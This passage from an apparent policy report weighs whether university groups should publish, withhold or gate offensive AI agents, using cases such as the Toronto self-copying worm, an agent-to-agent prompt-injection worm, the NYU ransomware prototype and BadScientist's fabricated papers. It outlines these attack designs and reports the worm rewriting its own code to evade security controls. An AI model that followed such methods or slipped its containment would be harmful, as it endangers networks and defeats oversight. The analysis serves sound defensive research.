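Public release matters most to people a gatekeeper would not know or trust. A security officer at a small college may have no contacts at Stanford, and a researcher in a poorer country may not fit an application form written for American universities. Happe and colleagues warn that gatekeepers could restrict access unfairly. They also worry that Europe and the Global South have little influence because American and Chinese companies control the leading models.

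In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, Righetti and Boulanin (2026) describe similar benefits in robotics, where open software and designs have made it easier for newcomers to enter the field. They think closing research indiscriminately would be very damaging. But they treat openness as a continuum and list controlled access as one way to keep many of its benefits.

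Free code removes only part of the cost of using an agent. The cheaper version of ARTEMIS cost $291 in model fees over 16 hours, and the better one cost $944. Someone must also supervise the agent, discard false reports and repair the flaws it finds. A poorer university may lack staff for this work more than it lacks software, so a subsidised testing service might help it more than a repository would. However, the service would need funding, whereas a repository costs its authors very little.

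The authors also cannot favour a poorly funded defender over a poorly funded attacker when anyone can download ARTEMIS. So far, neither seems to have shown much interest in it. Its repository has 513 stars on GitHub, according to SourcePulse's *ARTEMIS*, compared with 140,000 for Hermes. Stars measure attention, not use, but they suggest that both the benefits and the harms of this release have been modest.

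Training students fits more easily with gated access, because a university knows its students and can supervise them on an isolated network. Security teachers have long debated whether to teach attack techniques. Happe and colleagues cite two earlier studies which concluded that future defenders need to learn them, but that courses should include safeguards such as codes of conduct and supervision. A university can enforce these safeguards with its own students, but not with everyone who downloads a public copy.

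Using an agent does not necessarily teach students much. Happe and colleagues fear that if agents take over basic scans and log analysis, beginners will lose the tasks they used to learn from. The ARTEMIS study offers a more promising model. Its monitors were computer science students trained by the university's IT staff to recognise and stop unsafe actions. Righetti and Boulanin note that most technical universities do not teach students about dual-use risks. A class could work through a real release decision without anyone publishing the agent.

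### The Purdue release of unreviewed research

Researchers can also release what their agents produce. At Purdue University, Gusev and Bernal Neira gave large groups of ordinary coding agents a research area, scientific literature and computing tools, but no scientific ideas, and told them to keep making correct and useful progress. Within weeks, the agents had produced material for 45 possible papers in optimisation theory and physical science, including 22 full drafts, and proposals for eight programmes of laboratory experiments. The researchers published the unedited output as it stood on 25 September 2026, with examples of their prompts.

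The researchers had reviewed only part of the output and found no major scientific error in that part. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof, had verified some of the results, but the researchers had not yet checked for themselves that the verified statements matched the claims in the drafts. They estimated that a full review would take one person more than seven months, at three working days for each of the 53 items.

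Gusev and Bernal Neira give four reasons for not waiting. They think what the experiment reveals about agents matters more than any single result. They believe the issue concerns every field, and that publishing only the reviewed part would have hidden how much remained unreviewed. They expect agents to disrupt the system of academic credit, which they think is already losing credibility, and would rather this happened openly than in secret. They also argue that people notice new abilities too late. One of the models they used had been public for almost two months before they tried it on research.

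Publishing before review leaves the checking to other people. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that scientific publishing relies on authors to check their work first, and that this check is missing when agents produce more than their users can read. For example, their agents first reported certified results for 269 of 289 benchmark problems, then found that the checking program had accepted invalid steps. The agents corrected this before the release, and the final draft reports 203, but readers cannot know how many similar errors remain.

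Unchecked AI output has already burdened the maintainers of cURL, a widely used networking tool. They used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws, and about 15% of reports were valid. In 2025, as large numbers of AI-generated reports arrived, the share fell to 5%, and the project stopped paying in early 2026, according to Happe and colleagues. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of such programmes to the growing backlog of reports. The reports have since improved, but the maintainers now spend hours a day on the good ones.

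The comparison with Purdue is only partly fair. A maintainer has to read a report in case the flaw is real, but nobody has to open the Purdue repository. The researchers also made clear that most of the output was unreviewed, and they listed which results had computer-checked proofs. The extra work falls mainly on people working on the same problems, who may have to check whether a draft already contains their result and whether it is correct. The downsides that Gusev and Bernal Neira say they accept mostly affect themselves: errors under their names, and journals that may refuse work already made public.

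The researchers could have reduced the burden by reviewing a random sample first. At their own estimate of three days an item, ten items would have taken about six weeks, and the verdicts would have given readers a rough error rate for the rest. They could still have published everything afterwards, so that others could check the sample. A delay of a few weeks would have weakened only their argument about urgency.

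Misuse is a smaller concern here than with ARTEMIS, because the results are mostly theoretical and the agents ran in harnesses that anyone could already buy. But the prompts work in other fields with little change beyond the topic description. The Purdue agents also had full access to the computer they ran on, and Gusev and Bernal Neira admit giving security too little thought. They advise anyone repeating the experiment to use a separate machine with limited credentials. For fields in which a correct result could be dangerous, they recommend a further check on whether to produce or release it, since reviewers ordinarily judge only whether a result is correct, new and useful.

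## Choosing what to publish, withhold or share with vetted researchers

A research group can decide separately whether to release its paper, prompts, harness code, weights, logs and test environment, and it can give some people more access than others.

| Option | What it protects | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Nothing, apart from any safeguards in the code | Very little effort | Users remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies |
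| Staged release | Gives defenders time before the strongest version appears | Delay, and someone to decide when each stage begins | Others publish an equivalent first |
| Redaction | Makes the agent harder to rebuild | Outsiders cannot check the missing parts | A skilled reader fills the gaps |
| Test environment without the agent | Keeps the agent private while others test their own systems | Nobody can repeat the original experiment | Attackers use the environment for practice |
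| Gated access | Keeps the agent from strangers | Staff time for vetting | A recipient leaks a copy, or the vetting is arbitrary |
| Hosted access | Users never hold the code | Computing, monitoring and legal responsibility | Users evade the controls or copy the agent's methods from its output |
| Non-publication | Keeps even the idea private | Defenders learn nothing | Someone else has the same idea, or steals the files |

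Groups often combine these options, for example by publishing a redacted paper and offering the code to vetted researchers.

### Redaction and staged release

Redaction lets a group publish a finding promptly while leaving out details that would help someone misuse it. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argues that this works better for facts than for instructions. A hospital, for example, can share some facts about a patient and keep others private. But Shevlane sees no "sweet spot" at which readers of instructions for a dual-use technology know enough for only its good uses. They know either too little to use it at all or enough to use it however they like.

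Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers built in 2019. Its replies were often offensive, so the researchers published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Only people who found substitute code online could run the chatbot, and they had full access to it.

The argument is strongest for people who want to run the software. Someone defending a network may only need to know that an attack is possible, how fast it spreads and what traces it leaves, and a redacted paper can explain all of that. Redaction also protects more when the missing part is hard to replace. The code missing from DialoGPT was routine, but a purpose-built harness can take months to write.

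A detailed description of an agent makes it easier to rebuild. *Open CoScientist Agents* is an open-source version of the AI co-scientist, a closed system from Google DeepMind that proposes scientific hypotheses. Its code reproduces the original's division of labour between agents and the tournament in which hypotheses compete. The project is now dormant, and copying a design does not guarantee the same performance. Still, a group that withholds its code but describes every component should assume that someone can build a first version from the paper.

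In a staged release, the developer publishes a weaker version first and stronger ones later. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, because it thought the smaller versions would write less convincing fake news. They were also worse at most other things, so the method held back both good and bad uses. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, finds that staged release depends on coordination between developers. An undergraduate student reproduced GPT-2, and others later did the same.

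Agents are harder than models to release in stages by size, because a user can connect a small harness to a large model. A group could publish only the tools that inspect a network and leave out those that carry out attacks, but a competent programmer could add the missing tools. Stages based on time are more practical. The group might share the code only with defenders for six months and then reconsider public release. This helps only if the defenders use those months and somebody at the university is responsible for the second decision.

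### Structured access

Shevlane proposes separating the use of software as a tool from access to it as information. Under this approach, called structured access, people can use a system without receiving what they would need to copy or alter it.

The arrangement needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what, through vetting, rules, monitoring and limits on the number of requests. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing those restrictions or building an unrestricted copy. A developer who publishes the weights of a carefully trained model has only use controls, which users can remove by training the model further.

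Hosting the system on the developer's own computers makes both sets of controls easier to enforce. The developer can watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. An early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users could reach only through a web page or a programming interface. Shevlane also compares structured access with laboratories that make DNA to order and have to screen their customers' requests.

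Shevlane was writing mainly about trained models. Hosting an offensive agent raises an extra difficulty because, if outsiders choose the target, the university's computers carry out the attack. The university would have to verify that each user owns the target or has permission to test it, and its lawyers would want to know who is liable for mistakes. Hosting also doesn't keep everything secret, since users who receive full logs may be able to train another model on them, as Lù and Reddy did with logs from a commercial model.

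For many defensive studies, the group could run tests for outside researchers instead of giving them the agent. Shevlane suggests that researchers who want to examine a private model could send the developer an automated test, which the developer would run before returning the results. A security team could likewise send the university a detection program, and the group could run it against the agent on a sealed network. The outsiders would have to trust the group's account of the test, although an independent observer could watch it.

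The main obstacle is money, and Shevlane acknowledges that many academic laboratories may be unable to afford the infrastructure. He suggests a shared platform that would host many developers' systems, with experts employed to decide who can use each one. But a platform for offensive agents would attract thieves, since it would hold many dangerous systems in one place.

### The Toronto worm

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to another. Conventional worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so organisations can stop them by fixing the flaws those attacks exploit. In June 2026, researchers from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow presented a worm that works out a different attack for each machine (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*).

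The worm combines a harness with an open-weight model from 2025, used without further training, that is small enough to run on a single high-end graphics processor. The harness guides the model through three tasks: finding other machines, gaining control of one, and installing a new copy of the worm there. It also supplies technical information that a small model lacks. When the worm captures a machine with a suitable processor, it can run the model there and process requests from copies on other machines. The attacker therefore pays nothing for computing, and no model provider can cut the worm off.

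Guan and colleagues tested it on an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows systems and simulated internet-connected devices. They ran the experiment 15 times, each for seven days without human intervention.

| Result | Average per run |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities correctly identified | 31.3 |
| Machines on which the worm gained elevated access | 23.1 |
| Machines to which it copied itself | 20.4 (61.8% of the network) |

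The paper reports that 73.8% of the network was exploited, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. The 73.8% figure matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified.

The worm relied more on repeated attempts than on skill. Only 44% of its attempts to exploit a machine succeeded. The rest usually failed because the model chose a suitable attack but made mistakes in the code. Other copies kept trying, and once the worm controlled a machine, it copied itself there 88% of the time. It took about five days to reach half the network, much longer than a conventional worm would take.

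The researchers also included three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the machines, it had a document with public exploit instructions. As with the Illinois agent that Rohlf criticised, this shows that a model can quickly adapt published attacks, not that it can invent them.

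The test network was an easy target. Every machine had at least one planted vulnerability, every machine could reach every other, and none ran antivirus or other active defences. In a real company, the worm would have to find the weak machines among many well-protected ones without setting off an alarm. The main runs also used a shared pool of processors, so they did not test whether the worm could set up its model on a captured machine. The researchers tested this setup separately, and it succeeded in 68.8% of 32 attempts.

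Guan and colleagues argue that these limits do not affect their central finding that a self-sustaining worm of this kind is feasible. That is fair, but the release decision also depends on how much damage such a worm could do, and testing on a network without defences provides little evidence about that.

### What the Toronto group published and withheld

The group's earliest decision was to build the worm without any means of hiding, such as tools to cover its tracks or disguise its traffic, because the group did not need them to show that the threat was real. Guan and colleagues warn that someone else could add such features. But leaving them out would have some value even if the code leaked, unlike redaction or vetting.

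The group then edited the paper, leaving out parts of the model's reasoning process, many details of the harness and its tools, and the name of the model. It kept the general design, the success and failure rates, the containment measures and the traces that defenders could look for. For each detail, the researchers considered whether other scientists could still understand the threat without it.

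Withholding the harness probably gives the most protection, because Guan and colleagues attribute the worm's success mainly to it. Other small models had performed poorly in earlier tests with simpler harnesses. The team's general description of the harness will still help a capable group, but the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* notes that building such a worm requires technical expertise.

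The case for hiding the model's name is weaker. An attacker can choose among many open-weight models, including ones newer than the model in the study. Without the name, however, other scientists cannot check whether the result depends on an unusual property of that model. Hiding it gives some protection, because attackers need some trial and error to find a model that works, but a trusted reviewer should at least know the name.

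Before publication, Guan and colleagues consulted several university offices and told several Canadian government bodies about the threat. They say these conversations shaped their containment, access plans and publication choices. They do not name the bodies in their ethics statement or explain which decisions changed, so another university cannot easily copy the process.

The group plans to publish the test environment once the paper, which was still under peer review in June, has formally appeared. Other researchers could then compare agents or test defences on the same network. Attackers could practise on it too, but the added risk seems small because the flaws are already known and Incalmo's developers have published 40 test networks.

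The worm's code will not become public. Guan and colleagues say on their laboratory's website that they are working with the university on a vetting process through which qualified researchers could request the code for defensive research. Neither the laboratory nor the university appears to have announced since June that the process has opened. Until it opens, the code is in practice withheld from those researchers too.

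Vetting will have to cover an applicant's laboratory as well as the applicant. During the experiments, the worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get around local security controls, so the Toronto researchers kept it isolated using safeguards outside the machines it could control. A well-qualified recipient with a poorly isolated network could still cause an accident.

### How others reacted to the worm

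Outside commentators have said more about the threat than about the decision to withhold the code. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, called the work a "wake-up call" in an interview for Mogensen (2026), *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*. He added that AI can help repair weaknesses as well as exploit them. Lie did not take part in the study, but he is not fully independent of it, because he works at the same university as the researchers and commented on their manuscript.

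Others were less surprised. Cheek (2026), in *Autonomous AI worms mark a new era of adaptive cyberattacks*, described the worm as a confirmation rather than a breakthrough. Page (2026), in *You can't patch your way out of it*, found that some experts saw no reason to panic. Forrester, a research and advisory company, recalled in *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* the worm that Robert Tappan Morris released in 1988, which became one of the first internet-wide disasters.

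If Cheek is right, attackers learned little from the paper that they could not have guessed, which makes publication safer but also less urgent, because defenders could have guessed the same. Guan and colleagues take the stronger position that keeping quiet would have been unethical, because criminals and governments are probably doing similar work. This is a good reason to publish the finding, but it does not require publishing the code, and the group treated the two differently.

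The harder problem is how outsiders can verify a claim this serious. Nicolas Papernot, who supervised the project, has since called for universities to act as a "transparency bridge" by testing new AI models for cybersecurity threats before their public release (Pinto, 2026, *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models*). Universities would be more convincing in that role if they let other scientists check their most alarming results. Toronto could start with a few supervised demonstrations, which would not require sending the worm elsewhere.

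### Coscientist and the wait for regulation

University researchers have withheld an agent's code before. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) presented Coscientist, an agent from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Emerald Cloud Lab, a company that runs remotely controlled laboratories. Coscientist connected GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to web search, technical manuals, a program that runs code, and laboratory equipment.

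In one test, Coscientist had to carry out two standard types of chemical reaction with the materials available. It looked up the reactions, chose the ingredients, calculated the quantities and wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot. When one instruction failed, it consulted the robot's manual and corrected its code. Both reactions yielded the intended product. People moved the sample plates by hand but did not make the experimental decisions.

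Boiko and colleagues were concerned that such systems could help people make dangerous or illegal substances. They said they would release the full data, code and prompts only after the United States developed regulations on AI and its scientific uses. In the meantime, they published a simpler version of the software, which they warned might not produce the same results. The journal's reviewers could try the complete system through a web application.

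The web application was a sensible use of hosted access, because the reviewers could check the claims without taking a copy of the code. The case for withholding the rest is less clear, because Boiko and colleagues also state that others could reproduce their outcomes with publicly available agent software. If so, keeping the code private did little to hinder either scientists or people who wanted to misuse it.

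Making the release depend on regulation was a bigger weakness. The group did not specify which rules would be sufficient or who would decide, and it could not control when such rules might arrive. Three years later, neither the voluntary federal review of frontier models nor the laws in California and New York clearly meet the group's condition, because they do not address what a laboratory agent can do.

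It is unclear whether the full code has ever been released. In a March 2026 interview in Scientific American, *The chemist who taught AI to run the lab*, the group's leader, Gabriel Gomes, described how Coscientist had changed his laboratory's work but did not mention a release. Gomes had advised the White House on the risks and benefits of intelligent systems in 2023 and 2024. He acknowledged the potential for misuse and considered it society's job to minimise the harm.

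A group that wants to wait for better safeguards should set a date for reviewing that decision, perhaps a year later, as well as a condition for release. It could also name the university office that will take part in the review and commit to publishing the outcome, even if it decides to wait longer. By then, the code may be too old to matter. GPT-4 was the best model available to Coscientist in 2023, and a group starting now would have much stronger models and better public harnesses.

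### BadScientist and access on request

Some agents threaten the review of scientific papers rather than computers or public safety. BadScientist, built mainly at the University of Washington, writes papers about experiments that never took place. Its developers wanted to find out whether AI reviewers would notice. In Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), *BadScientist*, the agent used GPT-5 to invent results, draw graphs and write complete manuscripts, which three other OpenAI models reviewed.

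The researchers set the reviewers' standards using real ICLR conference submissions that humans had already reviewed. At a threshold meant to match the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%, the reviewers accepted 67% of the fabricated papers that claimed extraordinary improvements over earlier work, and at a slightly lower threshold they accepted 82%. In many cases, a reviewer expressed concern about a paper's integrity but still gave it a passing score.

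Telling the reviewers to look for fabrication did not solve the problem. In a trial with 100 papers, half of them genuine, the instruction increased the share that raised an integrity concern from 57.3% to 86%, but acceptances also rose, from 28% to 44%. The study used no human reviewers, so it shows a weakness in automated review but doesn't measure how often such papers would get through a real conference.

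Jiang and colleagues divided their artefacts according to who would need them:

- **Public:** the evaluation framework, a selection of fabricated papers and their reviews, the detection models and the analysis scripts.
- **On request, for authorised users:** the complete paper-writing agent with its prompts, specific exploits and the scripts for producing papers in bulk.

They also require a licence for all parts of the framework. Users have to declare what they intend to do and agree not to fabricate academic work for distribution.

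This division suits the study well because a conference that wants to test its automated reviewers can begin with the published papers and needs the generator only for fresh examples. The agent would also probably add most to existing risk through bulk production. A dishonest researcher can already ask a commercial chatbot to invent one paper, but flooding a conference with hundreds takes more work.

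The protection is still modest. Jiang and colleagues adapted their agent from The AI Scientist, an existing system for automated research, and their paper explains the five strategies the agent uses to make false results persuasive, so a programmer could build something similar without asking them. Fabricators could also run their drafts through the public detection models before submitting them, although those models were so unreliable that passing would prove little. The licence gives the researchers grounds to object to misuse, but they would have to discover it first.

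Their statement does not explain who counts as an authorised user or how long a decision should take. An informal process may be enough for an agent that could damage the scientific record but not shut down a hospital. Even then, the university should keep its own copy and a record of requests.

### Who decides, and who is left out

Critics of restricted access usually object that it gives the developer too much power. Shevlane accepts that developers may make bad decisions, have a commercial interest in the outcome and be accountable to nobody. Universities have fewer products to sell, but their researchers compete for credit. A group that controls the only copy of its agent can refuse access to a rival or critic, or delay its reply for a year.

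Shevlane's main reply is that governments or independent bodies could decide instead of the developer, by setting the standards and requiring a minimum level of access for outside researchers. Shevlane also distinguishes two meanings of "democratising" AI, which are letting many people use a system and giving them a collective say over how others use it. Open release achieves only the first. A hospital whose network is at risk, for example, has no more influence over a public repository than over a private one.

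Shevlane is less persuasive in arguing that wider availability often fails to spread power more evenly. The argument relies on an analogy with handcuffs, which mainly help the police because only they have the legal authority to arrest people. An offensive agent is useful without any such authority. A small college can use it to check its own network, and a lone criminal can use it against a much larger organisation. Gated access therefore deprives people with few resources of a useful tool, and a fair process has to make up for some of that loss.

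A university could reduce the unfairness with a few published rules. It should state who can apply and what security their laboratory needs, answer within a fixed period such as 30 days, and give reasons for a refusal. Someone outside the research group should hear appeals. An annual count of accepted and rejected requests would show whether the process works. Applicants without a secure laboratory could ask the group to run a test for them, so that the quality of their question matters more than their institution's wealth.

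Rules cannot prevent every leak. As Shevlane points out, people can easily pass on information and the developer cannot take it back. Each additional recipient increases the chance that a copy escapes, through carelessness as much as dishonesty. For the most dangerous agents, hosted tests are therefore better than sending out code, even to people the university trusts.

### Three releases of rising danger

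Suppose a university has built three agents on models that other organisations trained, so it has no weights of its own to release. One searches library catalogues and requests books. Another checks networks for default passwords and known flaws, similar to ARTEMIS, whose developers chose to release it in full. The third runs on an open-weight model and copies itself from machine to machine without human help.

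| Decision | Library agent | Network-testing agent | Self-copying agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Publish in full | Publish in full once the owners of any real systems have fixed the flaws found | Publish the finding, its limits and the signs of an attack, but redact the construction details |
| Prompts and harness code | Publish | Publish if an equally capable harness is already public; otherwise use gated access and set a review date | Withhold from the public, offer hosted tests of defences, and share copies only in exceptional cases |
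| Logs | Publish after removing personal data | Publish a summary and share full logs with vetted researchers | Publish overall results only |
| Test environment | Publish | Publish | Publish without the agent if it contains only known flaws |
| Reason to reconsider | The agent gains access to payments or private accounts | A new model makes the harness much more effective | An equivalent becomes public, or effective defences are in wide use |

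## Notifying others before publication and following the agent after it

Some of the people who could limit an agent's harm need to know about the agent before everyone else does. Computer security has an established procedure for this, called coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a weakness tells the people who can fix it and gives them time to do so before making it public. This procedure works well for disclosing a flaw that an agent finds but badly for disclosing the agent itself.

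### How coordinated disclosure works

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a company's file-sharing program. The researcher reports it privately, with enough detail for the company's engineers to reproduce it. The engineers confirm the flaw and estimate how long the repair will take, and the two sides agree on a publication date. Many researchers set a deadline at the start, often 90 days, so that the company cannot stall indefinitely. The researcher publishes the details after the company releases a patch, and a cautious researcher waits until most users have installed it.

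If the company does not answer, or if the flaw affects many companies, a national cybersecurity agency or a computer emergency response team (CERT) can pass on the report and coordinate a common publication date.

The procedure is a compromise in an old dispute. Happe and colleagues recall that many practitioners favoured "full disclosure", which meant publishing flaws and tools openly to force defenders to act, while software companies and CERTs preferred to coordinate privately.

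### Why it suits agents badly

Every step of vulnerability disclosure depends on a specific flaw that someone is responsible for and can fix. A general offensive agent has no single vendor to warn, and no patch would make it safe to publish, because it could exploit a different flaw. Happe and colleagues therefore consider disclosure practically infeasible for such agents.

Happe and colleagues argue that when an agent finds a flaw during a study, researchers owe the affected company the same notice as if a person had found it. This seldom comes up, because most academic agents repeat known attacks. Happe and Cito audited 54 papers on offensive agents and found only one that reported a new vulnerability, and its authors had told the vendor.

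For the agent itself, a notice works as an advance warning, not a request for a repair. Several kinds of recipient could use one.

| Whom to tell | What they can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of software the agent attacked | Repair the flaws it used | Flaws it finds later |
| Providers of the models it ran on | Watch for similar use and add safeguards | Use with downloaded weights |
| National cybersecurity bodies | Warn operators of important systems and reach many companies at once | Organisations that do not act on the warning |
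| Security companies | Learn to recognise the agent's files and traces | Altered versions that leave different traces |

The notice should name the models and versions tested, summarise what the agent achieved, describe the traces it leaves and give the planned publication date. Most recipients can act on this without a copy of the harness.

Few groups send such notices. Three of the 54 papers in the audit described telling a model provider about dangerous capabilities, and none of the papers that bypassed a model's guardrails mentioned reporting the bypass. The Toronto worm researchers also consulted Canadian government bodies. Happe and Cito want a common practice that gives providers enough time to add safeguards before a new method becomes widely known. Until one exists, each group has to choose its own waiting period, without a patch release to mark its end.

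### A worm that spreads between agent platforms

Disclosure is easier when the flaw is in the agents themselves. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) showed that hostile text can spread from agent to agent on three open-source platforms. They notified the maintainers of all three before releasing the preprint, which identifies the platforms only as Frameworks A, B and C.

The worm does not exploit a conventional software bug. Many personal agents keep notes and task lists in files, and the harness later loads these files back into the model's instructions. If an attacker posts a message in a channel that the agent reads, the agent may save some version of it. When the harness reloads the file, the model can mistake the text for an instruction and send it on to other agents. Zha and Wang describe the danger as a sequence:

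**tainted write (t₁) → exposed read (t₂) → high-risk action (t₃), where t₁ < t₂ < t₃**

The agent saves text influenced by an attacker, the model later reads it, and the agent then does something risky, such as running a command or messaging another agent. Each step may be permitted on its own, so ordinary permission settings do not detect the sequence as an attack.

Zha and Wang wrote a program that searches a platform's source code for places where such text could persist. It found 31 across the three platforms. In isolated tests, the worm spread through chains of three agents on every platform, and from one platform to another, without human help after the first message. Both models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the hostile instructions every time. They are older, inexpensive models, so this result may not hold for current ones.

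The preprint describes the type of flaw, the general method and a defence. The defence tracks which files contain untrusted text and stops the model from reading them while it can still take high-risk actions. If the agent has to read something untrusted, such as an email, it can't take those actions until a separate process clears it. In tests on Framework A, the defence blocked every attack the researchers had demonstrated. Zha and Wang also prove that no such worm can persist if the software checks every relevant read and action and never loses track of untrusted text.

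They withheld the platforms' names and versions, the locations of the vulnerable files, the hostile messages and the attack scripts. They plan to release more once fixes are available or an agreed date arrives. They also withheld the platform-specific patches, which could reveal the flaws they repair.

This division gives maintainers of other platforms enough information to check their own designs. It is less helpful to users, who cannot tell whether their agent is affected. They can still take general precautions. On Framework A, turning off messaging stopped the worm from spreading and turning off file writing stopped it from persisting, but turning off both also prevented the agent from doing its normal work.

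The anonymity also gives fairly little protection. Zha and Wang name OpenClaw and NanoClaw as examples of the general design, without identifying them as the systems they tested, and cite another team's worm for a specific platform. An informed attacker could draw up a short list of likely targets, so most of the protection comes from withholding the file locations and messages. Zha and Wang give no final deadline, so a maintainer who never produced a fix or agreed on a date could delay the full release indefinitely.

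If Zha and Wang publish their analysis program, it will raise the same problem as the general agent, because it can examine the source code of any platform, including those whose maintainers received no notice. They could reduce this risk by first running it on other popular platforms and reporting what it finds to the maintainers.

### Ransomware 3.0 and PromptLock

Defenders also need to know which suspicious files belong to researchers. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware (malicious software that typically locks a victim's files and demands payment). ESET called it PromptLock, but it turned out to be a prototype from New York University.

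The prototype described in *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) carries instructions in plain language instead of finished attack code. A language model uses these instructions to write new code for each computer. It surveys the machine, picks out sensitive files, chooses whether to copy, encrypt or destroy them, and writes a ransom note that refers to their contents. Because the code changes on every run, security software cannot rely on recognising a fixed pattern.

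Raz and colleagues used open models, partly because commercial providers would have blocked the requests or closed their accounts. The researchers left out any means of breaking into a computer, spreading to other computers or evading security software, so an attacker would have had to add these.

According to the university, the researchers had uploaded the prototype during testing to VirusTotal, which checks files against many security products and shares them with security companies. ESET found the samples there. The files looked like working ransomware, and nothing in them indicated that they came from a university.

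ESET cautioned in its announcement that the samples appeared to be a proof of concept or unfinished work, and that it had not seen them used in an attack. After the researchers contacted the company, it added that the samples closely resembled their prototype. It still described them as the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. The university agreed that the prototype was the first of its kind but said it would not work outside the laboratory.

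A line of text inside the program, naming the university, the project and a contact, would probably have prevented the confusion. ESET's analysts had examined the embedded instructions closely enough to work out what the program did, so they would probably have noticed such a label. Criminals could copy the label, so the university should also be able to confirm that a file is genuine. A security office that answers enquiries could keep a list of digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from each test file. A brief notice to the main security companies before the upload would also have helped.

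None of this would have kept the prototype private. VirusTotal's paying customers can download samples, so the upload made the program available to people the university had not vetted. A group that wants to know whether security products detect its agent should test them on isolated machines with uploads turned off. If it uses a public scanning service, it should treat the upload as a release and make the same checks beforehand.

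ESET was wrong about who made the sample, but the threat it warned of soon became real. Happe and colleagues describe JadePuffer, reported in July 2026, as the first documented ransomware operation carried out entirely by a language model. They do not link it to the New York prototype.

### The Cochise re-test

A notice sent before publication describes what the agent can do at that time, but later models can make the description obsolete. The clearest measurement of this comes from Cochise, a small harness built by Happe and Cito.

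Happe and Cito first tested the agent in early 2025 and reported the results in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025). The target was Game of Active Directory, a practice network of five Windows servers with simulated users and many deliberate weaknesses. OpenAI's o1 planned the attack and GPT-4o wrote the commands. The agent had six runs of two hours each. The researchers counted an account as compromised only if the agent obtained the account's password or could otherwise log in as its owner.

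The agent's 11 account compromises over the 12 hours involved only five different accounts. More than a third of its commands were invalid. It also got stuck on unpromising attacks in every run, and its planning component sometimes failed to pass on information that the next step needed.

Happe and Cito repeated the exercise in 2026 with newer models and five runs per model. They reported 15.77 and 37.75 compromised accounts an hour. Happe and colleagues put the improvement at 16 to 25 times but do not show the calculation. Dividing the new rates by the old one gives a wider range of about 17 to 41 times.

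The improvement cannot be attributed to newer models alone, because Happe and Cito also changed the harness. The 2026 version keeps a shared record of compromised accounts and other discoveries, which addresses one of the main faults of the 2025 version. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to run the 2025 code with a 2026 model and the 2026 code with the older models. The practice network is also a popular training exercise, so newer models may have been trained on published solutions.

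The number of accounts is also an awkward measure of skill, because one more successful step could multiply the total: an agent that takes control of the server managing a network's accounts can obtain many passwords at once. That step still matters to the network's owner, who would lose the whole network rather than a few passwords. In informal tests described on the project's page, Happe and Cito found that Claude Opus 4.6 could take over all three sections of the network within 90 minutes. The best open-weight model they tried, DeepSeek V3.2, sometimes took over one.

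Users can change the model by editing a single setting. They can also improve the harness, and the original paper's frank account of its failures helps them do so. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) names Cochise as the closest earlier work and presents fixes for four of its limitations. One makes the agent abandon an attack that takes too long. Another adds safety checks in the harness's code, where the model cannot simply ignore them. Later developers can therefore make an agent safer as well as more capable, but the original researchers cannot control which they choose.

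Happe and Cito acknowledge that Cochise could help attackers, but argue that attackers usually prefer ready-made tools to building their own. This argument is less reassuring once a harness is public, because the harness is then a ready-made tool, as PentestGPT was for the criminals who used it.

### Are the researchers responsible for later harm?

The person who aims an agent at someone else's network is the obvious person to blame for the attack. Whether the agent's developers share responsibility depends partly on whether someone can be responsible without being at fault.

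The philosopher Luciano Floridi's theory of distributed moral responsibility covers harms that arise from many small actions, none of them good or evil in itself. For example, one person might publish a harness, another train a model, and a third connect the two. As Happe and colleagues summarise the theory, everyone who made a relevant causal contribution is fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, though this default can be overridden. On this view, a university group could be responsible for an attack that became possible only after a model upgrade.

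The opposing view holds that people are to blame only for what they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. Happe and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical developer who gives an agent the best available safeguards against attacking the wrong systems. A user later installs a stronger model, which gets around the safeguards in a way nobody could have predicted. Blaming the developer would mean judging a decision by knowledge that did not exist when it was made. Happe and colleagues accept that the developer still contributed to the harm and may have other responsibilities, but think the case for blame is weaker.

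The thought experiment is persuasive partly because it assumes that nobody could have predicted the problem. A group releasing a harness today can foresee that models will improve and that one might defeat a safeguard, even if it does not know which model or how. The Cochise results make it harder to claim otherwise, and so does a project page that advertises how easily users can switch models. Yet only two of the 54 papers in Happe and Cito's audit acknowledged that better models would increase the potential for abuse.

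Floridi's approach has the opposite weakness, because it holds everyone who contributed fully responsible and so does not by itself determine who should act. The developers of the practice network and of the programming language also made Cochise possible, but they could do little about its misuse. Responsibility is a more useful guide when it depends on what each person knows and can still change.

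On that basis, researchers have a duty to consider foreseeable improvements before release, and they may have further duties afterwards. If a re-test shows that an agent has become far more dangerous, its developers can no longer call the new risk unforeseeable. Even if they don't deserve blame for the original release, they could deserve it for ignoring the result. The disclaimer of liability for misuse on the Cochise page may matter in court, but it does not settle whether the developers are morally to blame.

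### What a group can do after release

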